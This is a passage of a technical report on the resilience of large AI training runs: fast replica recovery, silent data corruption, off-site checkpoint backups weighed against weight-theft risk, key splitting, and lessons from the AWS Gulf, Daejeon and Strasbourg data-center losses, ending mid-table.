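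To rejoin at step 100, a recovering replica copies a healthy replica's state from the end of step 99 while the others train. It has calculated nothing for step 100, so it contributes a gradient of zero. It then receives the combined gradient and applies the same update as the others, which leaves all 12 replicas identical. The healthy replicas rarely have to wait for the copying.

Meta puts the total stall at three minutes for each failure, down from ten. In every 18 minutes, the cluster would then lose three minutes, run seven with 11 of its 12 replicas, and run eight at full strength:

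(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

The paper's formula has 11/18 where it should have 11/12, but its answer of 80% is correct for a three-minute stall.

The stalls Meta measured were longer. Handling the failure took about three minutes, and the replica's return added another 100 seconds. Together, these stalls would reduce effective training time to about 72%. Meta traced 90 seconds of the first stall to two avoidable causes, a software bug and a system that smooths sudden changes in power use. It had fixed the bug and found a solution for the other delay, which together would cut the total stall time to about three minutes. But Meta had not yet repeated the test at full scale, so the 80% figure is a calculation that assumes both fixes work.

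The method also uses more memory, because every replica has to hold the full training state. Smaller replicas would reduce the loss from each failure but require more copies. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

When a replica is missing, the model also learns from less data in that step, which could affect its quality. Meta couldn't afford to repeat full-size runs, so it used 256 GPUs to test this, training models with three billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens of text. In the harshest test, it removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps.

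Progress fluctuated more over short periods, but the overall results on training data and four evaluation sets were indistinguishable from those of uninterrupted runs. Reducing the size of each update when replicas were missing smoothed out the fluctuations. The test supports the method, but a model with several trillion parameters may not behave like one this small. Meta's researchers acknowledge this and point out that AI companies routinely choose training settings based on small experiments.

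### Other ways to recover faster

ByteDance has the strongest evidence from real use. Its effective training time ratio of up to 97% comes from a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs that had 175 incidents (about two a day), including 20 planned code changes. At that rate, each incident could take up about 20 minutes and still leave 97% of the time for training, so the result doesn't show that the same system could handle a failure every 18 minutes.

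Han and colleagues tested *TierCheck* on just 16 GPUs, with 20-billion-parameter models and staged failures. Loading the checkpoint and catching up took 9 to 10 seconds after a software crash, 18 seconds after the loss of a server, and 24 to 26 seconds after the loss of the whole rack. These times exclude detection and the restart, which take longest at Meta's scale. Saving after every step also slowed training of 40-billion-parameter models by 11 to 15%, far more than ByteDance reports for its own system. Some of the difference may be because Han and colleagues deliberately packed such large models onto 16 GPUs as a stress test.

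Between full checkpoints, *TierCheck* stores compressed gradients and drops most of the small values, so the recovered model is close to the lost one but not identical. There was no loss of accuracy in a test with repeated crashes, but the model had only 124 million parameters.

Some crashes leave the hardware in working order. ByteDance resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same machines, and another study put the share at 73% on 256 GPUs. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system for these cases. A separate program holds the training state in GPU memory, so the state survives when the training program crashes. A second copy of the training program, waiting on the same machine with its connections already open, then takes over.

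A crash can damage part of the GPU's memory or interrupt an update. *Leto* therefore keeps extra data in the server's main memory so that it can rebuild missing pieces. It updates the model in small chunks and keeps the old version of each chunk until the new one is complete. At most, the run has to repeat the interrupted step.

On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, with crashes staged every ten minutes, *Leto* recovered in 6 to 19 seconds, 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than the best alternative for each model. In the paper's simulation of 131,072 GPUs, it kept 95 to 96% of the time productive if every failure left the hardware usable. When only half of failures did, its lead over a system that reloads checkpoints from memory was about four percentage points.

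The simulation may be too optimistic about recovery at that size. With a failure every ten minutes, the rival system was productive at least 83% of the time, which implies it lost less than two minutes per failure. Meta needed up to ten minutes to restart a somewhat smaller cluster.

*SPARe* assigns each share of the training data to several groups of GPUs, so that when one group fails, the surviving groups can compute the missing share. It has been tested only in simulation, where Lee and colleagues found that it takes two to three times the normal computation but finishes training 40 to 50% sooner than ordinary duplication.

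| System | Test setting | Measured result | Calculated or simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's production system | 9,600 GPUs for three months | Up to 97% productive time | None needed |
| Meta's replica recovery | One short run on 98,000 GPUs | Stalls of 3 minutes at failure and 100 seconds on return | 80% effective training time |
| *TierCheck* | 16 GPUs, staged failures | 9 to 26 seconds to reload and catch up | None at larger scale |
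| *Leto* | 6 and 72 GPUs, staged crashes | 6 to 19 seconds to recover | 95 to 96% productive time on 131,072 GPUs |
| *SPARe* | Simulation of up to 600,000 GPUs | None | 40 to 50% less training time than with duplication |

### Silent data corruption

A faulty chip sometimes returns a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. GPU memory has codes that detect and correct many errors, but the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* notes that these codes don't cover the circuits that do the arithmetic. Because accelerators combine their results after every step, one wrong gradient can change every copy of the model.

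If a hardware fault corrupts the training state, the next checkpoint saves the wrong values. Reloading that checkpoint brings the error back, so the operator has to return to one saved before the fault began. Saving after every step doesn't help if the software has already deleted those earlier checkpoints.

Meta traced the 37 interruptions in its numerical category to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. Smaller errors can look like normal training noise.

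Standard tests miss many faulty chips, and ByteDance says Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of them. When other checks fail, ByteDance reruns a reduced version of the training job on groups of machines. In its example, it splits 24 machines into six groups of four, and one group gives a wrong result. It then puts those four machines in different groups and repeats the test. The faulty machine is the only one in both failing groups. This method works only if there is one faulty machine and the fault appears in both rounds. ByteDance took an average of 71 minutes to resolve incidents in which a calculation produced an invalid number, compared with a minute and a half for common GPU software errors.

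Other methods try to catch the error during training. The Laguna team regularly compares a hash, or short fingerprint, of the weights in each replica. The replicas should be identical, so a difference reveals a fault. But if a wrong gradient has already reached all the replicas, they will be wrong in the same way and the hashes will still match.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look instead for suspicious updates and recompute the latest step when they find one. This limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. When researchers corrupted 100,000 values in tests reported in *TrainSDC* (2026), unprotected training broke down, while protected training stayed close to a fault-free run. With ten corrupted values, the protection added an overhead of 1.65% for one model and 6.76% for another. On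 a large cluster, even 1.65% could exceed the time lost to corruption, so operators may prefer checks with less overhead and a long history of checkpoints.

### When most of the cluster fails

All these recovery methods work best when most of the cluster survives. ByteDance chooses its number of spares by assuming that servers fail independently. It has four spares for 1,024 servers, so if a network switch failed and disabled 32 of them, the company would have to request the other 28 replacements from the cloud.

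A power cut across the site would be worse because it would erase every copy in memory, including all 12 of Meta's replicas, and leave only the checkpoints on disk or in remote storage. Meta writes a full checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. A power cut would therefore lose about 17 minutes of work on average, and training could resume only after the power and cooling returned.

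If a fire also destroyed the storage, the company would need a copy kept at another site.

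## Storing checkpoints at other sites without making theft easier

A company that stores a checkpoint at another site can resume a training run even after losing a whole campus. But a checkpoint contains the model's weights, which a thief could use without paying for the training, so every extra copy needs guarding.

### Size and transfer time

At the usual 14 bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters has a checkpoint of 14 terabytes. Over a fully used link of 100 gigabits per second, sending it takes:

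14 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ (100 × 10^9 bits/s) = 1,120 s ≈ 19 minutes

The weights alone, at two bytes each, total 2 terabytes and take less than three minutes to send. A satellite terminal that sends 100 megabits per second would need 13 days to send the full checkpoint.

A checkpoint's size depends on the training method. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the common figure of 16 bytes per parameter measures memory use. That figure includes two bytes for gradients, which a checkpoint can omit because the next step recalculates them, leaving 14. The Muon optimizer keeps one running average where the usual method keeps two, so its checkpoints need only about 10 bytes per parameter by the formula in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025). Storing both averages at lower precision takes four or two bytes instead of eight, according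 to *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025), which would bring the total to 10 or 8.

Another way to shrink the copies is to save half of the model's layers each time and combine two saves after a failure. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMTailor* on models with seven and eight billion parameters. The method halved the storage, and the resumed runs ended with the same training loss as the originals, though scores on one set of medical questions fell by two or three points. Half the layers in the combined copy are older than the rest, so a run resumed from it can't exactly match the original.

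### What the weights alone preserve

If only the weights survive, the company has a working model that it can offer to users or train further. It loses the more precise copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. Sun and colleagues warn that resuming without the optimizer values can cause large spikes in the loss or noisy updates, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls these values essential for a successful restart. Engineers can keep the first updates small while the averages build up again, but the run will take a different course.

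A restart also needs the training code, the settings and the data. These should have off-site copies too.

### How often to send a copy

Suppose a company starts sending a checkpoint to another site every hour, and each copy takes 19 minutes to arrive. If a disaster strikes just after a copy arrives, the company loses 19 minutes of training. If it strikes just before the next one arrives, the company loses 79. The average loss is 49 minutes, compared with a little over 12 hours if copies are sent daily.

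At $20 million a day for a gigawatt of equipment, losing a site destroys an average of about $0.7 million of work with hourly copies, $10 million with daily copies and $70 million with weekly ones. If the chance of losing the site is 10%, the expected loss is about $1 million with daily copies and $7 million with weekly ones. Daily copies are probably frequent enough, since checkpoints at the site itself handle everyday failures. Daily copies need an average of only 1.3 gigabits per second, compared with 31 for hourly copies.

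### What a thief needs

The owner needs all 14 bytes per parameter to continue the run exactly, but a thief needs far less. RAND, a US research organization, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that models still perform decently with four bits per weight. At that precision, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, one twenty-eighth of the full checkpoint, and fits on a portable drive. If the model is built from many "experts", sections that each handle only some of the input, the theft of even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous.

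Each copy of a checkpoint adds another storage system, more keys, more staff with access and a transfer that somebody could intercept. The people trying to steal the checkpoint may include foreign governments and the company's own employees, according to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). They will look for the least secure copy. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists less secure copies among the ways to bypass a company's main defenses. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of an industry security group said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

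### Rules for limiting copies

RAND describes five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The table leaves out SL1, which is meant to stop amateurs.

| Level | Meant to stop | Rules on copies and transfers |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Most professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers, and staff prevent or regularly search for copies that break the rules |
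| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central stores, approval by several people for each full copy, and at most 20 people able to make one |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits data leaving the site to, for example, 5% of the weights' size per year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network that lets out at most 50 gigabytes a month, apart from weights sealed in special tamperproof devices |

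The two highest levels effectively rule out sending backups over a network. At a limit of 5% of the weights' size a year, sending the weights alone would take 20 years, and sending the full checkpoint would take 140. At a limit of 50 gigabytes a month, sending the full checkpoint would take 23 years.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top level, written with contributions from security staff at several AI companies. It requires systems with direct access to the weights to sit in an enclave within a single facility. A company may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly, and any transfer above the hardware limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

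A courier can still carry backups to another site. A 14-terabyte checkpoint fits on a few solid-state drives, and a 12-hour trip delivers it at the equivalent of 2.6 gigabits per second, twice the rate daily copying needs. The trip makes each copy 12 hours older on arrival, so the average loss rises to about 24 hours of training.

Neither document focuses on backups. RAND studies only theft and leaves the model's availability to others. Thiergart and colleagues include availability in their goals, but their draft has no section on contingency planning, the part of NIST's catalog that covers backups. They concentrate on measures that take years to prepare and expect companies to take most other controls from existing standards.

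Broader guidance asks for both secrecy and recovery without saying how to balance them. SecurityWeek reports that advice led by the US National Security Agency tells organizations to protect weights, plan for secure deletion and prepare for disaster recovery. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, written for NIST by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), recommends checkpoints for surviving hardware faults and warns that attackers could intercept traffic between sites, but gives no specific advice on off-site copies. It acknowledges that AI data center security lacks established standards.

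The strictest rules are the most disputed. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. The experts also disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data would work.

### Weighing loss against theft

Suppose that during a training run, each storage site has a 10% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of a theft, all independent of one another. With three full copies, the company loses the model only if all three sites fail, but a thief needs to succeed at just one:

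Loss: 0.1³ = 0.1%

Theft: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

The company can instead split the secret so that any two of the three sites can rebuild it, while one alone reveals nothing. It then loses the model if two or more sites fail, and a thief has to succeed at two or more:

Loss: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Theft: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

| Arrangement | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
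| One full copy | 10% | 1% |
| Three full copies | 0.1% | 3% |
| Split, any two of three sites | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Split, any two of five sites | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Going from one full copy to three cuts the chance of loss by 9.9 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by about two. That is worthwhile only if a theft would do less than about five times as much harm as a loss. A government worried about what a rival could do with the model might well think theft is worse than that. Splitting the secret among three sites makes both loss and theft less likely than keeping a single copy, and splitting it among five makes both less likely than keeping three full copies.

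These figures leave out the training cluster, where the weights have to be readable for the chips to use them. If thieves have a 1% chance there too, adding three full copies elsewhere raises the total risk of theft to 3.9%, while adding a set split among three sites raises it to only 1.03%. Splitting the backups can't bring the total below the risk at the cluster itself.

### When the sites share a weakness

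The results depend heavily on independence. Suppose one tenth of each site's theft risk comes from a cause common to all three, such as an administrator who can log in everywhere. The chance of theft from the two-of-three arrangement becomes:

(3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) + 0.001 ≈ 0.12%

That is four times the earlier figure, and most of it comes from the shared cause. A shared cause raises the risk of loss in the same way. If one tenth of the 10% chance of losing a site comes from a shared cause, the chance of losing all three full copies rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

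Distance between the sites protects against fires and storms, but not against an administrator with access to all of them. A flaw in backup software that all the sites use could let an intruder read or erase every copy. If every site encrypts its copy with the same key, a thief who steals that key can decrypt any copy. The sites therefore need different administrators and, where possible, different software. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle to traffic between facilities, requiring it to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

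### Encrypting the copies and splitting the key

Splitting a 14-terabyte checkpoint into secret shares is cumbersome because each share is as large as the original. It is easier to encrypt the checkpoint, store the encrypted file at every site and split only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long.

The usual method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Let the secret be 7, and choose a random slope, say 5. The line's height is then 7 + 5x, and the three holders receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two holders can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7 at x = 0. One holder alone can't find the secret, because a line through a single point can have any height at x = 0. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret, and use curves when recovery must require more than two shares.

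Because a key is so small, the company can store shares of it away from the encrypted copies. Suppose three sites hold copies and five other places hold shares, any two of which rebuild the key, and each location has the same odds of loss and theft as before. The company loses the model if it loses all the copies or at least four shares, and the chance of that is about 0.15% (0.1% + 0.05%). A thief needs one copy and two shares, and the chance of getting them is about 0.003% (3% × 0.1%). Theft is therefore much less likely than with three unencrypted copies, while the risk of loss is almost the same.

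The key is most exposed during a recovery, when two shares are combined on one computer. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder carry out part of the decryption, so nobody ever has the whole key. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) note that NIST is still working on standards for such methods and that researchers have defined their security in different ways.

Erasure coding looks similar but provides no secrecy. In a simple version, one site stores the first half of the checkpoint, another stores the second half, and a third stores a combination of the two that can be used with either half to rebuild the other. Any two sites can restore the checkpoint, and the total storage is 21 terabytes, compared with 42 for three full copies. But a thief at the first site gets half the model in readable form. Companies can still save space this way if they encrypt the checkpoint before coding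 it.

### Losing the keys with the site

If the only decryption key is on a server at the training campus, a fire that destroys the campus also makes every remote copy unreadable. The same happens if the key is stored elsewhere but the fire destroys the only login system that can release it. Enough key shares to reconstruct the key must therefore survive the loss of any one site, along with the software and instructions for using them.

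Requiring every share is dangerous too. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) cancelled an election because it couldn't decrypt the result. The cryptographer Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts that three trustees each held part of the key and all three parts were needed, but one trustee had lost his. The association now requires only two of three, according to heise online's *WTF*. If each share has a 10% chance of being lost, needing all three gives a 27% chance of failure, which is worse than keeping a single copy of the key.

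RAND's highest security level rules out any alternative system for recovering a lost key, because a thief could also use it. A key that any two of five holders can rebuild arguably complies, since it tolerates lost shares without adding a separate means of access. A company that instead keeps one key with no way to recover it risks losing its backups through a single mistake.

### Erasing, checking and testing copies

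An intruder who wants to do damage may delete the backups before attacking the training site. Some storage systems prevent anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting a file before a set date. A disconnected drive in a vault gives stronger protection because nobody can reach it over a network, but staff have to update it.

Copies that nobody can delete also remain available to thieves, and a checkpoint from late in a training run may be nearly as valuable as the finished model. If each checkpoint is encrypted with its own key, the company can destroy that key to make every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies nobody has found, though this does not protect unencrypted copies. If the key is split into five shares, any two of which can reconstruct it, the company must destroy at least four.

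To detect damage or tampering, the training site can compute a hash of each file and sign the hash with a key that the storage sites don't have. Staff at those sites check the hash when the copy arrives and again every few months. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the training site saved it. The check can't detect silent corruption that happened before the save, so the company still needs some older checkpoints.

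A draft AI security profile from NIST calls for protected, regularly tested backups of critical AI assets, according to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For a checkpoint, a full test means rebuilding the key, decrypting the files, loading them on a cluster away from the original site, and running enough steps to compare the results with the original run. If a large enough cluster isn't available, a smaller one can at least confirm that the files decrypt and load.

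Each test also brings the key and the readable weights together in another place, where they could be stolen. Staff can practice most of the procedure on a worthless model of the same size, with its own split key, and use the real checkpoint only occasionally.

### What off-site copies cost

Storing checkpoints is cheap compared with the cost of an AI campus. If each of three sites keeps seven daily, four weekly and three monthly copies, each stores 196 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storage at all three sites costs about $140,000 a year. Sending the daily copy to one site uses just over 1% of a 100-gigabit link's daily capacity.

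Staff would cost more, at $5.4 million a year for twelve guards and administrators at each of the three sites, assuming $150,000 per person. The total would be about $5.5 million a year, which is what a gigawatt of equipment costs in six or seven hours.

If a run has already used a gigawatt for 30 days, repeating it would cost about $600 million. Cutting the chance of losing the run from 10% to 0.15% is worth about $59 million, more than ten times the yearly cost of the copies. The harm from a theft is much harder to estimate in dollars, which is a reason to spend more on guards and separate key holders before adding another copy.

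## What happened when whole data centers were lost

There is no public record of anyone losing a frontier training campus. The closest cases are losses at cloud and government data centers in the Gulf in 2026, South Korea in 2025 and France in 2021. All three operators had backups of some kind, but some copies were too close to the damage, and others had no spare machines to run on.

### Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf regions

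Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centers into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers and built to fail independently of the others. A region's zones are all within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can move between them quickly (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). The sites have guards, fences and alarms to keep out intruders, but these are not meant to stop missiles.

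On March 1, 2026, AWS (2026) reported that objects had struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates at about 4:30 p.m. local time, starting a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators. AWS advised customers to restart their systems in the region's other two zones or in another region. About 17 hours after the strike, one of those two zones also lost power. AWS reported a failure at its Bahrain region within the same few minutes.

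AWS later confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE sites directly and that another had struck close to one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, calls the strikes simultaneous, but AWS's log records the two UAE failures 17 hours apart. A customer who followed the first advice could therefore have moved into the zone that failed next.

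With two UAE zones down, nobody could start new servers anywhere in the region. The website and command-line tools that customers use to manage their systems also broke, when many needed them to move their systems out of the region. By March 3, software changes let customers save and retrieve new files, but full access to older ones depended on repairing the damaged sites.

### Who kept their data

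After a 2016 outage in Sydney, AWS explained that it copies each virtual disk to several servers in the same zone, which protects against a broken server but not the loss of the zone. AWS designed its S3 file storage to survive the total loss of one zone, and S3 kept working normally after the first UAE strike. When the second zone failed, many requests to read or save files failed. Christian points out that customers who want a copy in another region have to arrange it themselves.

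| Where the customer kept its data | What happened in spring 2026 | Status on September 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the first UAE zone hit | Out of reach from March 1 | Permanently lost |
| In storage spread across the UAE zones | Usable until the second zone failed, then many errors | AWS still working on recovery |
| Only in Bahrain, even across several zones | Largely usable until a second zone failed in April | Permanently lost unless copied out in time |
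| In a region outside the Gulf as well | Remote copy unaffected | Available for restoring work elsewhere |

Bahrain is the clearest evidence of the limits of multi-zone redundancy, because AWS said the damage there exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand. AWS says most customers moved out during the roughly one month between the two failures. It doesn't say how many stayed or how much data they lost.

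The other region also has to be far enough away. AWS has separate regions in Bahrain and the UAE, but the same war damaged both within a day. A UAE customer whose only remote copy was in Bahrain could have lost both copies. AWS recommended moving to Europe, the United States or the Asia-Pacific.

Some customers could not legally do that. Christian notes that banks, hospitals and government agencies often have to keep their data inside their own country. An AI company would have a similar problem if its security rules confined the model's weights to one facility.

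The early repair estimates were far too optimistic. On March 1, AWS expected to recover the first zone within hours. The next day it expected the work to take at least a day, and by April 30 it expected several months. On September 15, 198 days after the first strike, it announced that some of the data was permanently lost. It had posted no newer notices by mid-November. AWS is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE but has given no reopening date, and it plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

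Further strikes caused part of the delay, so the first estimates may have been reasonable for the damage known at the time. But an operator that loses a site in a war should start moving its work immediately instead of waiting for repairs. The UAE is now considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### The battery fire in Daejeon

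South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs computers for government ministries at a center in Daejeon. On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out there while workers were moving lithium-ion backup batteries. The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* places the start in a fifth-floor computer room, while Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) places it in the basement. The fire burned for almost a day and destroyed all 384 batteries.

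The data center fire in South Korea destroyed 96 government systems, and staff shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*. Officials later put the total of affected systems at 709. The outage disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards and cremation bookings.

For disaster recovery, NIRS gave some systems a standby server that could take over immediately. For others, it only replicated the data, so staff would still have to find a machine and set it up. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that 4.3% of the systems had a standby server and 2.9% had replicated storage. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server.

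Most of their data survived anyway. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 had backups. The exception was G-Drive, where each official could store up to 30 gigabytes of work files. All 858 terabytes on it were lost.

G-Drive's 858 terabytes were small enough to copy. At the $20 per terabyte a month assumed earlier for checkpoints, a second copy would cost about $206,000 a year. A 100-gigabit link could send all the data in 19 hours.

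The building's equipment recovered much faster than the services. Cooling was working again about 33 hours after the fire started, and more than half of the network equipment had restarted by then, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. But only half of the 709 systems were back after 21 days. The fire had destroyed just 96, which suggests that at least 250 of the others were still down.

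The last systems came back online after 95 days, in a cloud at another government center in Daegu, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. The government promised stricter safety standards, duplicate systems and real-time backups. Lawmakers approved 392 billion won for the following year, about $280 million at 1,400 won to the dollar, which is more than a thousand times what storing a copy of G-Drive for a year would have cost. The money was for emergency equipment, cloud services, disaster recovery and the gradual relocation of the aging center.

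### The fire in Strasbourg

The French cloud company OVHcloud had four working data centers side by side on one campus in Strasbourg. Fire destroyed one of them, SBG2, on March 10, 2021. Data Center Dynamics describes it as a 2-megawatt building with room for 30,000 servers.

The official French investigation, BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), found that the fire began almost simultaneously in a battery room and in a UPS in another room, but did not establish the cause. The batteries were lead-acid, so replacing lithium batteries would not entirely remove the risk of fire.

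SBG2 had wooden floors and openings that let outside air cool the servers. Within 15 minutes, smoke had set off detectors on every floor. The campus had no automatic extinguishing system, and its only hydrant supplied too little water.

The backup power also hindered the firefighting. Firefighters couldn't safely use much water while the building was live, and the campus had no easily accessible main switch. Staff had to disable the generators, which would otherwise have started automatically when the grid supply stopped. After that, the batteries could still supply power for about 20 minutes. All of SBG2 was burning by the time the electricity was safely off, which BEA-RI estimates was at about 2:30 a.m., nearly two hours after the first alarm.

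The fire destroyed four of the 12 rooms in SBG1, a neighboring building made from shipping containers. SBG3, also next to the fire, had less damage, partly because a wall designed to resist fire for two hours shielded it. Staff had left some of its fire doors open as they evacuated, which weakened the protection. A fireboat that arrived at about 3 a.m. helped save the other buildings.

OVHcloud had also switched off the rest of the campus. About 3.6 million websites were down at the worst point, and Datacenter Forum (2021) reported that the surviving buildings would not restart that day. Some backups were at the same site as the originals. Any stored in SBG2 burned, and undamaged copies in other buildings were inaccessible until the power returned.

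BEA-RI recommended that OVHcloud check the fire risk at all its sites and practice shutting off the power in Strasbourg. It also called for automatic extinguishing and more fire-resistant buildings. The investigators treat these measures as complementary, since an alarm gets people out but does little to save the servers if nothing slows the fire.

### Recovering data, services and buildings

| Loss | Data | Services | Buildings |
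|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 2026 | Lost if held only in one UAE zone or only in Bahrain | Most customers running in other regions by September | No reopening date by mid-November |
| Daejeon, 2025 | 95 of 96 destroyed systems had backups, but G-Drive was lost | Half back in 21 days, all in 95 | Cooling back in about 33 hours, with relocation planned |
| Strasbourg, 2021 | Originals and backups lost if both were in SBG2 | Surviving buildings still off at the end of the day | SBG2 destroyed, and one third of SBG1's rooms |

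In the Gulf, customers with copies of their data and spare servers elsewhere got their services back long before AWS could repair the buildings. In Daejeon, cooling was back within two days, but some services took three months to return. Operators therefore need separate recovery time targets for restoring data, finding working machines and repairing the building, rather than a single target for the whole site.

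### How a training cluster compares

Restoring the data should be easier for an AI company than it was for the Korean government. Staff at Daejeon had to bring back 709 separate systems, while a training run needs only one recent checkpoint and the code, data, login systems and keys to use it. The 95 days at Daejeon are therefore probably a poor guide to how long restoring a training state would take.

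The shutdowns beyond the damaged areas are more relevant. At Daejeon, 85% of the systems in the first count stopped because staff switched them off, not because the fire reached them. A fire in one hall of an AI campus could likewise stop all the others, especially if they share power equipment. A campus with hundreds of generators and large batteries could take longer to make safe than the Strasbourg site did. Halls without backup power, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta, might be quicker to make safe.

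None of the three cases shows how many accelerators would survive such an event. Smoke and firefighting water might ruin equipment that the flames never reach, and liquid-cooled racks could fail differently from the ordinary servers in Strasbourg. The cases are also weak evidence of how often such losses happen, because they are known for being so severe. Zones and spare servers handle many smaller failures that never make the news.

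The biggest difference for AI is that replacement machines are harder to find. AWS's customers needed ordinary servers, which its other regions could supply. Even so, on the first day the extra demand in the undamaged UAE zones caused delays and shortages of some types of server. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, said that capacity for running AI models was already scarce. Replacing a gigawatt training campus would take 500 times the 2 megawatts of ordinary servers needed to replace SBG2, and all of that power would have to go to accelerators connected closely enough to work on one training run.

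## Resuming a training run on other clusters

To keep training after losing a campus, a company can arrange a second cluster in advance or spread the run over several sites from the start so that the surviving sites can continue.

### What the new site must have

A restart needs all of the following:

- a complete checkpoint, saved before any corruption began
- the training data, with a record of how much of it the run has used
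- the training code, with the same settings and library versions
- keys to decrypt the files and logins to start the job
- staff who know the run and can work on the new cluster
- enough accelerators, with enough memory for the training state
- a network that suits the way the run divides the model

Files and keys are easy to copy in advance, so whether a run can restart probably depends on the accelerators and the network. *Agora* (2026), which describes training over the internet, lists three assumptions behind ordinary large-scale training: a fast network with a known layout, identical accelerators, and a stable pool of machines under one operator. A cluster borrowed at short notice may meet none of them. For example, a run that splits each layer of the model among 72 GPUs in one rack would slow down badly on a cluster whose fastest links join only eight.

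OpenAI trains on Nvidia GB200 supercomputers at Oracle's site in Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater data centers, and both use the same networking protocol. If the destination has enough spare capacity, moving a run between them should take much less new software than moving it to unfamiliar machines.

### Fitting the checkpoint to different machines

A model's weights are arranged in large tables, and each accelerator saves some of the rows. Suppose eight accelerators each saved 1,500 rows of a 12,000-row table. If four accelerators take over, each needs 3,000 rows and reads two of the old files. If five take over, each needs 2,400 rows, so the first reads all of one file and 900 rows of the next. An index in the checkpoint lists where each row is stored. The optimizer values move with their weights, and the move doesn't change any weight or optimizer value.

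When a run resumes on fewer accelerators, each one needs more memory. A 28-terabyte checkpoint takes up 3.4 gigabytes on each of 8,192 accelerators but 55 gigabytes on each of 512, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results.

Engineers also have to decide whether to keep the same batch size, the amount of data the model processes before each update. If half the accelerators are gone, each of the others can process two portions of data in turn and add up the gradients before updating. Each step then takes twice as long but gives the same result apart from tiny rounding differences. Halving the batch instead keeps the steps short, but the updates become noisier and engineers may have to make them smaller.

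A larger cluster can speed up the run only to a point. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains that returns diminish sharply once the batch exceeds a "critical" size. It cites research in which that size grows with roughly the square root of the training data, so quadrupling the data only about doubles the critical batch size.

Switching to another manufacturer's chips is harder, because programs tuned for the original chips, and the software that connects those chips, need rewriting. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta uses Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own chips, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. After years of Nvidia-specific development, Meta had to adapt its whole system to train well on AMD GPUs. A company can't do that in the week after a fire, so if its spare cluster uses different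 chips, it has to adapt its training code beforehand and keep testing it.

Chips also differ in which low-precision number formats they can process quickly. The new chips can round the checkpoint's more precise copy of the weights to a format they support. If that format is larger than the old one, training will be slower and use more memory. The rounding will also differ, so the run can't continue exactly as before. Engineers can repeat a few hundred steps from an older checkpoint on the new chips and check that the loss follows the original curve.

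### Finding enough accelerators

| Source of machines | Cost before a disaster | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
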